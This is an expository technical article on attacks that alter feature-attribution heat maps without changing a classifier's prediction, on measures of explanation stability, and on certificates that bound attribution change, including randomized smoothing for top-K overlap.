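# Certified stability of AI explanations: how attributions can be guaranteed and used as a reliability standard

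## Attributions, how they can be changed, and what a certificate is

A feature attribution is a list of scores showing how much each input feature contributed to a machine-learning model's output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels and the scores form a heat map. Engineers use attributions to debug models, auditors use them to inspect models, and a heat map may influence where a doctor looks next. Since 2017, researchers have shown that a tiny change to the input can greatly change the heat map while the model's decision stays the same. One response is certified stability, a mathematical proof that, for a given input, no change up to a stated size can alter the attribution by more than a stated amount.

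A toy alarm shows what an attribution is and how a small change in the input can reverse it. Two temperature sensors give readings x₁ and x₂, the model outputs the higher one, f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), and the alarm sounds when the output passes 0.9. When the sensors read 1.00 and 0.99, the alarm sounds, and an operator wants to know which sensor set it off. A common method is to take the gradient, which measures how fast the output rises when each reading rises slightly. Raising x₁ slightly raises the output by the same amount, while raising x₂ slightly changes nothing, so the attribution is (1, 0). If each reading then drifts by 0.01, to 0.99 and 1.00, the output is still 1.00 and the alarm still sounds, but the attribution becomes (0, 1).

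### The main families of explainer

An explainer is a procedure that produces an attribution from a model and an input. Dozens of explainers exist, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces the differences between them to choices that users rarely see, such as which reference input to compare with and what it means for a feature to be absent.

Gradient methods start from the calculation in the alarm example. The plain gradient takes little compute to calculate, but *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes its maps as noisy and cluttered. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input (such as an all-black image) to the real one and multiplies by the difference between the two, so the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for those inputs. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies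 of the input with random noise added. In the alarm example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns the attribution (1, 0) into roughly (0.53, 0.47), and after the drift it becomes (0.47, 0.53), a much smaller jump than without smoothing.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from the output score, dividing it among the neurons of each earlier layer under rules that conserve the total. Grad-CAM, an activation method, uses gradients to weight the feature maps inside a convolutional network, which gives a coarse map of regions. The remaining methods change the input and observe the output. RISE covers random parts of the image and combines the masks, weighting each by the output it produced. LIME samples variations near the input and fits a simple model to the outputs. SHAP estimates Shapley values, a concept from game theory that measures a feature's average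 contribution over all the orders in which features can be added. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2025) compares twelve explainers from across these families.

Different explainers can give very different attributions for the same decision. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns scores of 1.00 and 0 to the alarm's readings of 1.00 and 0.99, while the Shapley values are 0.505 and 0.495. Both pairs add up to the output. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on real tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Anyone who claims that explanations are stable therefore has to specify the explainer.

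### How an attribution attack works

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, wrote the search for damaging changes as an optimisation problem. Let I(x) be the attribution for an image x and let D measure how far two attributions differ. The attacker looks for the change δ that will

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and an unchanged predicted class,

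where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker differentiates D with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases D, clips the result back to the limit ε, and repeats. At the end the attacker keeps the image with the largest D among those that the network still puts in the original class. There is one technical snag. Many image networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Their second derivative is zero almost everywhere, which leaves the search no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues got round this by using a smooth substitute, the softplus function, during the search and then testing the finished image on the original network.

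Their experiments, published at the AAAI conference in 2019, used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a pre-trained network, classified correctly. Each attack ran for 300 steps and targeted one of three explanation methods, the plain gradient, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, which is a relative of LRP. Some attacks lowered the scores of the top pixels, and others shifted the heat map's centre of mass or drew the map toward a chosen region. In one example, the network recognises a trailer truck before and after the attack, but the heat map moves to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack, but it was not immune.

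Top-K overlap counts how many of the K highest-scoring features are the same before and after a change. It is a harsh measure for images, and a low value alone does not establish that a person would see a different map. In their experiments, randomly moving every pixel up or down by 8 (evidently on the usual scale of 0 to 255), with no attacker involved, left on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. The paper's appendix reports that this noise left the overall shape of the maps largely unchanged, presumably because nearby pixels had merely swapped ranks. The deliberate attacks lowered the overlap further, and the centre-of-mass version also produced the largest visible shifts.

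Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map imitate a target of their choice. They minimised

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

over the altered image x′, where h is the explanation map, hᵗ the target map, g the vector of network outputs and γ a weight. The first term pulls the map toward the target and the second holds the output still. For each of six explainers, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients and LRP, they attacked 100 randomly chosen images on VGG-16, a standard convolutional network. They took each target map from a second image, so that a photograph of a dog, say, ended up with the explanation of a cat. No classification changed, and the median change in the output vector was of the order of 10⁻³. Three other architectures gave comparable results.

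Neither team attacked Grad-CAM, RISE, LIME or SHAP, and both needed full access to the network to compute gradients. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) used only the model's predictions and explanations. The attack takes an image from the class the model ranked second, selects the features that image's explanation scored highest, and blends them faintly into the original. On ViT-B16, a vision transformer, explained with a SHAP variant of DeepLIFT, blending in a tenth of the features at 6% strength changed the explanation by 109% (summed absolute differences relative to the original map), compared with 56% for Gaussian noise. The model's confidence moved by 2.4 percentage points. On ResNet-18, an older convolutional network, the same settings changed the explanation by 53%, compared with 50% for noise. The weakness therefore persists in a newer architecture, but how much a black-box attacker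 gains over noise depends heavily on the model.

### Why curvature makes the attack possible

A linear model, f(x) = w·x, has the same gradient, w, at every input, so an attacker can't change it by changing the input. For other smooth models, a small input change δ shifts the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Ghorbani and colleagues used this to explain why attributions for images are so easy to change. In a single non-linear unit, q(w·x), changing every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign produces a relative change in each score of about ε‖w‖₁ times q″/q′, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. That sum can grow with the number of pixels even when the Euclidean length of w stays fixed, so pixel changes too small to see can together have a large effect on the scores.

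In that one-unit model, the same nudge also changes the prediction, which would reveal the attack. An attacker can avoid this in deeper networks, where Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changes the attribution fastest can be orthogonal to the direction that changes the prediction score fastest.

Dombrowski and colleagues explained this geometrically. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who must keep the output constant moves along this surface, so the attribution changes direction as fast as the surface bends. In the alarm example, the inputs with output 1.00 form two straight edges that meet at the point (1, 1). The readings (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) lie on either side of that corner, and the gradient turns by ninety degrees between them. The gradient is correct at both points. Ghorbani and colleagues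 stress that the fragility comes from the network, not from a malfunction of the explainer.

For networks with softplus units, and under conditions that include a gradient bounded away from zero, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λmax| d(p, p₀) ≤ βC d(p, p₀).

Here h is the gradient scaled to length 1, p and p₀ are two inputs on the same surface, d is the distance between them along that surface, and λmax is the largest curvature nearby. The constant C depends on the network's weights, and β sets how sharply the softplus bends, with lower values giving a smoother curve. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the right-hand side grows without limit.

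Their remedy was to compute the explanation on a copy of the network with β near one and leave the model that makes the predictions unchanged. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed explainer were much less effective. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but required more computation. Part of the gain comes from changing what is measured, from sensitivity at a point to average sensitivity over a neighbourhood. Randomized smoothing replaces a function with its average or majority output over randomly noised inputs, and uses the same averaging to obtain provable limits.

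### Perturbation sets, norms and certificates

A guarantee applies to a specified set of changes, called the perturbation set. Researchers usually define this set using a norm, which measures the size of a change δ = (δ₁, …, δd). The l2 norm is the ordinary length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δd²). The l∞ (l-infinity) norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. The drift in the alarm example has an l∞ size of 0.01 and an l2 size of about 0.014.

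For images, the l∞ and l2 sizes of the same change can differ greatly. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 features, and moving every one of them by 8/255, or about 0.03, makes an l2 change of about 12. A radius therefore means little without the norm and the scale. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) uses a box in which every feature has its own allowed interval, which is equivalent to an l∞ limit when all the intervals have equal width.

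A certificate is a proved bound that holds for every member of the perturbation set, either with certainty or with a stated confidence. Suppose the alarm's sensors read 1.00 and 0.80. If neither reading moves by more than r, sensor 1 still has the higher reading as long as 1.00 − r > 0.80 + r, which means r must be below 0.1. This proves that the attribution (1, 0) holds for all the infinitely many changes within that limit. The certified radius is the size of the largest change that a certificate covers. It measures only stability, so an explainer that returned (0.5, 0.5) for every input would be perfectly stable but useless to the operator. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) also warns that a very stable map can point to a misleading region.

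A cruder proof might establish only a radius of 0.05 for those readings. It would still be valid, because a sound bound can understate the true radius but never overstate it. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) applies the same idea to top-K overlap, writing R* for the smallest overlap that any change in the perturbation set can cause. Computing R* exactly is probably intractable for modern networks, so the paper computes a certificate R^cert ≤ R* instead.

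An attack gives an upper bound on R*. If an attacker finds a change that leaves 300 of the top 1,000 features in place, R* is at most 300. If a certificate for the same explainer and perturbation set guarantees 200, R* is between 200 and 300. Wicker and colleagues describe their bounds as sound but not complete, and accept looser bounds because they are faster to compute.

Some certifiers rely on random sampling, so their certificates come with a confidence level, such as 95%. The remaining 5% is the chance that unrepresentative samples produced a wrong certificate, not the share of perturbations that the guarantee does not cover.

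A certificate is different from a defence's record of surviving attacks. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) describe a defence that averages several explainers. It held up well when the attacker had targeted only one of them, but an attacker who knows about the averaging can target the average. Wicker and colleagues note that adaptive attackers overcame earlier defences against attacks on predictions, and they expect heuristic defences of explanations to be vulnerable in the same way.

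Random testing leaves a similar gap. Although its subtitle includes "Trust Certification", *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) computes robustness by adding Gaussian noise to the input and averaging how much the explanation changes. For the alarm with readings of 1.00 and 0.90, noise of standard deviation 0.03 flips the attribution in fewer than 1% of draws, so such a score would be near 0.99. But someone who deliberately shifts each reading by slightly more than 0.05 can flip it every time.

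Even if we record the worst draw instead of the average, ten draws would miss the flip about nine times in ten. *FRInGe* (2026) uses ten draws for a sampled maximum of its own, and accordingly presents its score as an approximation "rather than an exact worst-case bound".

### Three questions behind the word "stability"

The discussion so far concerns whether the attribution changes when the input changes. Researchers also use "stability" and "robustness" for two other properties, and guaranteeing one of the three does not guarantee the others.

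One property that can be certified is whether the prediction holds when only the selected features are kept. *FAME* (2026) works with abductive explanations, which are subsets of features that guarantee the prediction however the other features vary within an allowed domain. An abductive explanation is minimal if dropping any one feature breaks the guarantee. In the alarm at 1.00 and 0.99, sensor 1 alone is such an explanation, because the alarm will sound whatever sensor 2 reads. Yet at this same input, a drift of 0.01 reverses the gradient. If the alarm instead used the average of the two readings, its gradient would be (0.5, 0.5) everywhere, but neither sensor alone would guarantee the alarm, since a low reading from the other could silence it.

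The other property is whether the attribution survives a change of model or data. Suppose the two sensors hang side by side and always agree in the recorded data. Models that output x₁, x₂ and their average then make identical predictions on every record, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) generalises this to data that lie on a lower-dimensional surface within the input space. Someone who retrains the model can preserve its outputs for inputs on that surface while freely choosing its derivatives in directions that point away from it. Attackers can use this to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive attribute.

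Explanations can also change without an attacker. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) reports that explanations obtained under different ways of measuring distance between data points may not be interchangeable, even when predictive performance is similar. Work on shifts in the training data has also produced certificates, but these bound the influence of individual training examples rather than the scores of input features (*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, 2025).

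Wicker and colleagues define stability separately for changes to the input and changes to the model. Both definitions bound the gap between each feature's largest and smallest gradient, the first over a box of inputs and the second over a box of model parameters. The second definition covers small adjustments to the weights, but a model retrained from scratch may well have weights far outside any such box, even if it makes the same predictions.

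## Which stability measures can be certified

A certificate bounds how much an attribution can change, and researchers have proposed several measures of that change. Some have provable limits for ordinary networks, some only for smoothed explainers, and some have no finite worst case. In the formulas below, A(x) is the attribution for an input x, and x′ is a nearby input.

### The measures in use

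Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, compared the change in the attribution with the change in the input. Their local Lipschitz estimate is

L̂(x) = max ‖A(x) − A(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂, over all x′ within a distance ε of x.

A value of 5 means that, for the worst neighbour, the attribution moves five times as far as the input. The name comes from Lipschitz functions, whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. To look for the worst neighbour, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses earlier results to choose each new point. They allowed 200 tries per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search produced a nearly identical picture that changed the network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but changed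 the gradient map markedly. For categorical data, where small changes to the input make little sense, they compared each test example with other test examples close to it.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, left out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change itself:

SENS(x, r) = max ‖A(x′) − A(x)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x.

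Monte Carlo sampling estimates max-sensitivity by drawing random neighbours of the input and keeping the largest change in the attribution. A limit L on the ratio of attribution change to input change also limits max-sensitivity, because the attribution can then change by at most L·r within a ball of radius r around the input.

The reverse does not hold, as the two-sensor alarm shows. Its gradient jumps by a distance of √2 when the second reading overtakes the first. If the readings differ by g, the jump is g/√2 away, so the ratio is 2/g. That is 200 for a gap of 0.01 and 20,000 for a gap of 0.0001, and the ratio is unbounded when the readings are equal. Max-sensitivity stays at √2 in all these cases. The gradient of a ReLU network also jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so for inputs close to a switch the ratio mostly measures how close they are.

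Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argued that a stability measure should also take account of what happens inside the model. An explanation may change because the model has started to process the input differently. Their three relative stability measures share one form,

max ‖(A(x) − A(x′)) / A(x)‖ / max(D(x, x′), c),

where the division by A(x) is feature by feature, x′ ranges over neighbours with the same predicted class, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For relative input stability, D is the proportional change in the input. For relative representation stability, it is the proportional change in the output of an intermediate layer, which requires access to the network's internals. For relative output stability, it is the change in the logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into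 probabilities.

Proportional changes allow comparison between explainers whose scores have very different ranges, but they fail when a score is zero, as in the alarm's (1, 0). Definitions also differ between papers. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024), a study of networks that recognise human activities from skeleton data, describes relative output stability in terms of predicted probabilities, so its values are not comparable with values based on logits.

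Two further measures compare a pair of attributions, a and b, without reference to the size of the input change. Cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Spearman's rank correlation looks only at the order of the scores. With n features and no ties it is

1 − 6·Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's rank in the first list and its rank in the second. Researchers usually calculate both for an input and a noisy or attacked copy of it, then average over a test set.

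The choice of measure can determine whether an attribution counts as stable. With SmoothGrad, the alarm's attribution changes from about (0.53, 0.47) to (0.47, 0.53). The cosine similarity is 0.99, which suggests near-perfect stability, but the rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible value, because the two features swap ranks. An operator who only wants to know which sensor mattered more would care about the rank correlation.

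### Why a search gives an optimistic answer

Most of these definitions contain a maximum over infinitely many inputs, and the usual computations try a finite number of them. The result is therefore a lower limit on the true worst change:

largest change found ≤ true worst change ≤ certified bound.

A longer search can only raise the first number, and a better proof can only lower the last. Until the two meet, the true value is known only to lie between them. Publishing only the first number makes the explainer look at least as stable as it is, and usually more stable.

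This also affects comparisons between explainers, such as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's conclusion that perturbation-based explainers like LIME were less stable than gradient-based ones. The smaller search budget for LIME and SHAP doesn't explain that result, because it could only have made those two look more stable. But the true worst cases of the gradient methods are unknown, and a stronger search might narrow the difference or reverse it.

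In high dimensions the distance can be extreme. Take an input with 1,000 features and let the perturbation set be the ball of radius r around it in the l2 norm. Let the model be

f = w·x + k·max(0, δ₁ − r/2),

where δ₁ is the change in the first feature. The gradient is constant on each side of a plane that lies half a radius from the input, and when δ₁ passes r/2 the first score jumps by k.

The part of the ball beyond the plane fits inside a smaller ball of radius √0.75·r, because a change that has used up r/2 in one direction has at most √(r² − r²/4) left for all the others. Volume in 1,000 dimensions grows with the 1,000th power of the radius. A uniform random sample therefore crosses the plane with probability at most

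(√0.75)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.75⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶³.

A random change spreads its length over all 1,000 directions and typically moves only about 3% of the radius in any one of them. Even a billion billion samples would almost certainly all stay on the near side of the plane, where the attribution is constant, so the sampled max-sensitivity would be exactly zero. An attacker who knows the network can find the full change, k, with one step of slightly more than r/2 straight toward the plane.

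A better search would help with this model but not with every model. For any finite set of queries, one can construct a second function that gives the same answers at every queried point but has a narrow spike of any height somewhere else. Someone who sees only these answers can't tell the two functions apart, so a bound based on them is valid for both only if it allows for the spike, which can exceed any finite bound. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because both functions give the same answers. Choosing queries at random doesn't help either, because the spike can be narrow enough to make a hit arbitrarily unlikely.

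Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, accept this limit openly. With query access and a finite budget, they aim only to certify a region approximately. They look for the worst value of a quality score rather than the largest change, but the logic is the same, and the worst value in a sample is never worse than the true one. For uniform sampling they prove that Q queries come within a chosen margin of the true worst value with probability at least

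1 − exp(−Q·F),

where F is the share of the region whose values lie within that margin. The guarantee depends on F, which the person running the test doesn't know in advance. In the 1,000-dimensional example F is at most 3 × 10⁻⁶³, and a 95% chance of finding the jump would take about 10⁶³ queries.

So queries alone are not enough. An engineer can use knowledge of the network, replace the explainer with a smoothed one, or accept a guarantee about random cases instead of the worst case.

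### Worst case with knowledge of the network

For a ReLU network, the plain gradient does not change unless a unit switches on or off. Levine and colleagues describe a method by Lee and colleagues (2019) that certifies this stability by calculating the radius of the region in which the network is linear. Let zᵢ be the input to unit i before the ReLU. Within the linear region, the distance from x to the point where that unit switches is |zᵢ(x)| / ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖₂, and the smallest of these distances over all units is a certified radius. For alarm readings of 1.00 and 0.80, this radius is 0.2/√2, or about 0.14. In the 1,000-dimensional example it is r/2, which is exactly the distance to the jump.

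The weakness is that the guarantee ends when any unit switches, however unimportant that unit is. A large network has so many units that a very small change to the input may switch one, even if that switch barely alters the attribution map.

A looser approach allows the switches and calculates an upper limit on their effect. Wicker and colleagues calculate such limits over a box of inputs. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the extra unit is either off or on, so the first score is either w₁ or w₁ + k, and the certified change is k. The attack also found a change of k, so k is the true worst change. In deep networks, the limits for successive layers compound, usually leaving a wide gap between the certified change and the largest change an attack finds.

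A limit on distance can be converted into limits on some of the other measures. If the attribution a moves by at most B, and B is smaller than the length of a, the new attribution's cosine similarity to a is at least √(1 − B²/‖a‖²). Two features keep their order if their scores are more than √2·B apart. In the SmoothGrad version of the alarm, the attribution moves by at most about 0.08, which guarantees a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. But the order is guaranteed only for scores more than 0.11 apart, and the alarm's scores are about 0.06 apart. An image map can have thousands of nearly equal scores, so very few pairs would pass this test, which makes it hard to obtain a useful worst-case limit on the rank correlation of the whole map.

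The relative measures are harder to certify. Agarwal and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant of the underlying model can bound relative input stability. Dividing a bound B on distance by the smallest score in the attribution and by the constant c also gives a bound on any of the three relative measures. This bound is usually enormous, and it doesn't exist if any score is zero.

### Worst case for a smoothed explainer

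Averaging over random noise removes the jumps, so even the ratio measure has a finite limit. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) contains a theorem to this effect for SmoothGrad and for C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs. It gives both methods the Lipschitz constant

L = ∇f_max / (2σ),

where ∇f_max is the maximum size of the model's gradient and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. More noise gives a lower limit, steeper models give a higher one, and the number of features does not appear.

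The constant looks too small, at least if ∇f_max is the greatest length the gradient can have. For f(x) = |x|, the gradient is −1 or 1, and the smoothed gradient rises at zero with a slope of about 0.80/σ, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 0.50/σ. In the alarm example, with noise of 0.1, the theorem would limit the change from the drift to 0.071, but the SmoothGrad attribution changes by 0.080.

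A constant that does hold for any model whose gradient is never longer than G is

L = √(2/π)·G/σ ≈ 0.80·G/σ.

The smoothed attributions at x and x′ are averages of the same gradients, weighted by two copies of the noise distribution, one centred on each input, so they can differ only as much as the weights do. For Gaussian noise, the total difference in weight is at most √(2/π)·‖x − x′‖/σ. No gradient is larger than G, so the attributions differ by at most G times that amount. For the alarm, this bound is 0.113, and the true change is 0.080.

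In the 1,000-dimensional example, noise with σ = r turns the jump into a gradual rise. About 31% of the noisy copies of the original input already cross the plane, and the worst change in the first score within the ball falls from k to 0.38k. But noise of that size in 1,000 dimensions has a typical length of about 32r, so the attribution describes the model's average behaviour over a far larger neighbourhood than the certificate covers.

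Yeh and colleagues found that careful smoothing need not make an explanation less accurate. In most of their experiments, it reduced both sensitivity and infidelity. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the output change predicted by the scores and the actual change. Sarpong and Commey add that this result concerns fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood, which can conflict with fidelity at the input itself.

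An engineer can only estimate the smoothed attribution from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate comes with a confidence level. Certification also requires knowing G or finding a substitute for it. Levine and colleagues scale every score to between 0 and 1, which lets them certify top-K overlap for any explainer with bounded scores, without analysing the network.

### Guarantees for an average or a new random case

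Sampling is a reliable way to estimate averages, though not the worst case. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 inputs at random, perturbs each one at random, and averages the cosine similarities. These lie between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, applies. It gives 95% confidence that the true average is no more than 0.08 below the measured one. The inequality does not apply to the ratio measures because they have no upper limit.

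Conformal prediction, which was developed to put error margins around predictions, uses only the order of the results. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, a preprint from August, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) propose applying it to the difference quotient, the ratio of attribution change to input change used in the local Lipschitz estimate. For each input, they sample neighbours, take the upper tail of the quotients and convert these values into an upper confidence bound, without needing a Lipschitz constant for the network.

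In the standard form of the method, the conversion starts by calculating an instability value for each of 199 calibration inputs and sorting the values. A new input is then drawn from the same source, and its value is calculated in the same way. If the 200 inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new value is equally likely to land at any of the 200 positions. The probability that it is no higher than the 190th smallest calibration value is therefore at least 190/200, or 95%. The argument does not depend on the network, the explainer or the shape of the distribution.

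The guarantee covers only a new random input and randomly sampled neighbours. The 95% is an average over inputs, so coverage may be much lower for some groups of inputs than for others. If every input had a hidden plane like the one in the 1,000-dimensional example, all the sampled quotients would be zero, and so would the conformal bound. That bound would be correct for random neighbours, but an attacker could still produce the full change at every input. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which fails if the incoming data drift away from the calibration data or if someone chooses the inputs deliberately. Shakhovska and colleagues note that weighted versions of the method can handle a limited shift in the inputs, and they recommend abstention for larger shifts.

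Their evidence for this particular bound is thin. They describe it in prose and refer to a figure panel for the result, but that panel shows how scarce data and corrupted labels combine to affect prediction error. The stability they measure in their main experiments is a different quantity,

S = 1 − cos(φ, φ⁰),

where φ is a model's overall attribution profile and φ⁰ is a reference profile. For a classifier trained on Telegram messages, S rose from 0.13 with 4,000 training examples to 0.33 with 300, against a limit of 0.20 that they had set for an acceptable explanation. These are averages over six random seeds, and they show how the explanation changes when the model has less data to learn from. They don't bound the effect of a small change to an input.

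### Separability across repeated runs

LIME and some versions of SHAP rely on random sampling, so they can produce different attributions for the same model and the same input. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, published in August, measure this source of instability. They run the explainer 50 times on an unchanged input and estimate a distribution for each feature's score. The distance between the distributions p and q of two features is

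d(p, q) = 1 − ∫min(p, q) / ∫max(p, q),

which is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top-ranked features for which every pair is at least a threshold distance apart. Conti and colleagues use a threshold of 0.9. For two normal distributions with the same spread, that works out at average scores about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

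They compared LIME, SHAP, DiCE (which derives its scores from altered examples that change the prediction) and a random baseline on four tabular datasets. For a random forest, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's on every instance of two datasets, where SHAP gave practically the same scores on every run. On the other two datasets, SHAP's k was at least as high on 74% and 96% of instances.

A deterministic explainer with no tied scores gets a perfect result on this measure. The plain gradient of the alarm is (1, 0) every time the operator recalculates it, even though a drift of 0.01 in the readings would reverse it. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that even an explainer that returns arbitrary but distinct constants can reach the maximum.

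They prove that the distances approach 1 as the number of runs grows, provided the scores settle on distinct values. This gives no error margin for 50 runs and no worst case over inputs. In an extension to groups of features, they report the share of explanations "certified as separable", but this only means that the explanations pass the threshold with estimated distributions. The estimates can also be optimistic. On one dataset, the distances appeared too large with only five runs.

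The measure could support a guarantee about random cases, although the paper doesn't develop one. Repeated runs on a fixed input are independent draws from the same distribution. If one feature outscores another in all of 50 runs, a binomial calculation gives 95% confidence that it will do so in at least 94% of future runs. A user would then know whether to expect the same ranking from another run, but only for that input.

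### Which measure admits which guarantee

In the table, B is a proven limit on how far the attribution moves, and "random case" means a new case drawn the same way as the test cases.

| Measure | Usual computation | Worst case, known network | Worst case, smoothed explainer | Random case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Search for the largest ratio | Yes for smooth networks; can be infinite at a ReLU switch | Yes, 0.80·G/σ | Conformal bound on sampled ratios |
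| Max-sensitivity | Largest change among random neighbours | Yes, from limits on each gradient entry | Yes, 0.80·G·r/σ | Conformal bound on sampled changes |
| Relative input, representation and output stability | Largest ratio among neighbours with the same prediction | Indirect and very loose; none if a score is zero | Indirect and very loose; none if a score is zero | Conformal bound, if no score is zero |
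| Cosine similarity | Average over noisy or attacked copies | Yes, if B is smaller than the attribution's length | Yes, on the same condition | Average or conformal bound |
| Rank correlation | Average over noisy or attacked copies | Weak; only scores more than √2·B apart keep their order | Weak, for the same reason | Average or conformal bound |
| Attribution separability | 50 runs on an unchanged input | None | None | Order of two features in a new run on the same input |

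## Certifying the most important features by averaging over noise

Levine and colleagues use rescaled scores instead of a gradient limit. Rescaling loses little for most readers of a heat map, who care more about which features score highest than about the exact values. Their certificate for top-K overlap extends a theorem about smoothed classifiers.

### Why an average over noise changes slowly

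Let h be any function of the input with values between 0 and 1, such as one feature's rescaled score. To smooth h at an input x, an engineer adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every feature, evaluates h on the noisy copy, and averages the results over many copies. With infinitely many copies, the average is

h̄(x) = E[h(x + ε)], where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Even if h jumps, h̄ can't. Its slope follows from Stein's lemma, which *GREAT Score* (2023) gives in this form:

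∇h̄(x) = E[ε·h(x + ε)] / σ².

The right-hand side contains no derivative of h, so it doesn't matter how abruptly h changes. In any one direction, the noise has an average absolute size of 0.80σ. Since h never exceeds 1, the slope of h̄ is at most 0.80/σ. This bound can be tightened to 0.40/σ, because the slope is steepest when h is 1 on one side of x and 0 on the other, and then only half of the noise contributes.

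A sharper limit takes the current value of h̄ into account. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.90) ≈ 1.28. Suppose h̄(x) = z, and an attacker moves the input by a distance ρ. The cloud of noisy copies then moves by ρ/σ standard deviations. The average falls most when the function equals 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, and the attacker moves the input straight toward the boundary. For the average at x to be z, the boundary must be Φ⁻¹(z) standard deviations from x. The move reduces this distance to Φ⁻¹(z) − ρ/σ, so the average falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − ρ/σ).

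No other function with the same average can lose more. The flat boundary already assigns the value 1 to the points where the old cloud is densest relative to the new one, and any other choice moves some of that weight to points that the new cloud reaches more easily. The same argument in the opposite direction limits how far the average can rise:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − ρ/σ) ≤ h̄(x′) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) + ρ/σ).

Φ⁻¹(h̄) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Levine and colleagues proved this independently of *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), which contains a different proof.

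Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, had used the flat-boundary argument for classifiers. Their smoothed classifier returns the class that the original classifier chooses most often on noisy copies of x. If the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the smoothed prediction stays the same for every change with an l2 size below

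R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

At this distance, the lowest possible value of p_A equals the highest possible value of p_B. For σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.64. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone, because for any larger change some classifier with the same probabilities would switch its answer.

In the alarm example, with readings of 1.00 and 0.80 and noise of 0.1, sensor 1 has the higher reading in 92% of noisy copies. The formula then gives a radius of 0.14, which is exact because the two readings can become equal at that distance.

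The theorem assumes nothing about the network, so it works at a scale that most other certifiers can't handle. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as both correctly classified and stable up to an l2 radius of 0.5. The smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67%. Each certificate used 100,000 noisy copies of the image and took 110 seconds, with at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, and it grows slowly as more copies are added.

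### The certificate for top-K overlap

An attribution has many scores instead of one winning class, and several of them can be high at once. Levine and colleagues smooth each score separately and ask when one feature is certain to stay above another. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, a change of size ρ can lower the first score by ρ/σ and raise the second by ρ/σ. They combine both movements in a floor function,

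L(z) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − 2ρ/σ).

If the lower bound on one feature's score is at least as high as another feature's score, the two features can't switch order anywhere within the radius ρ.

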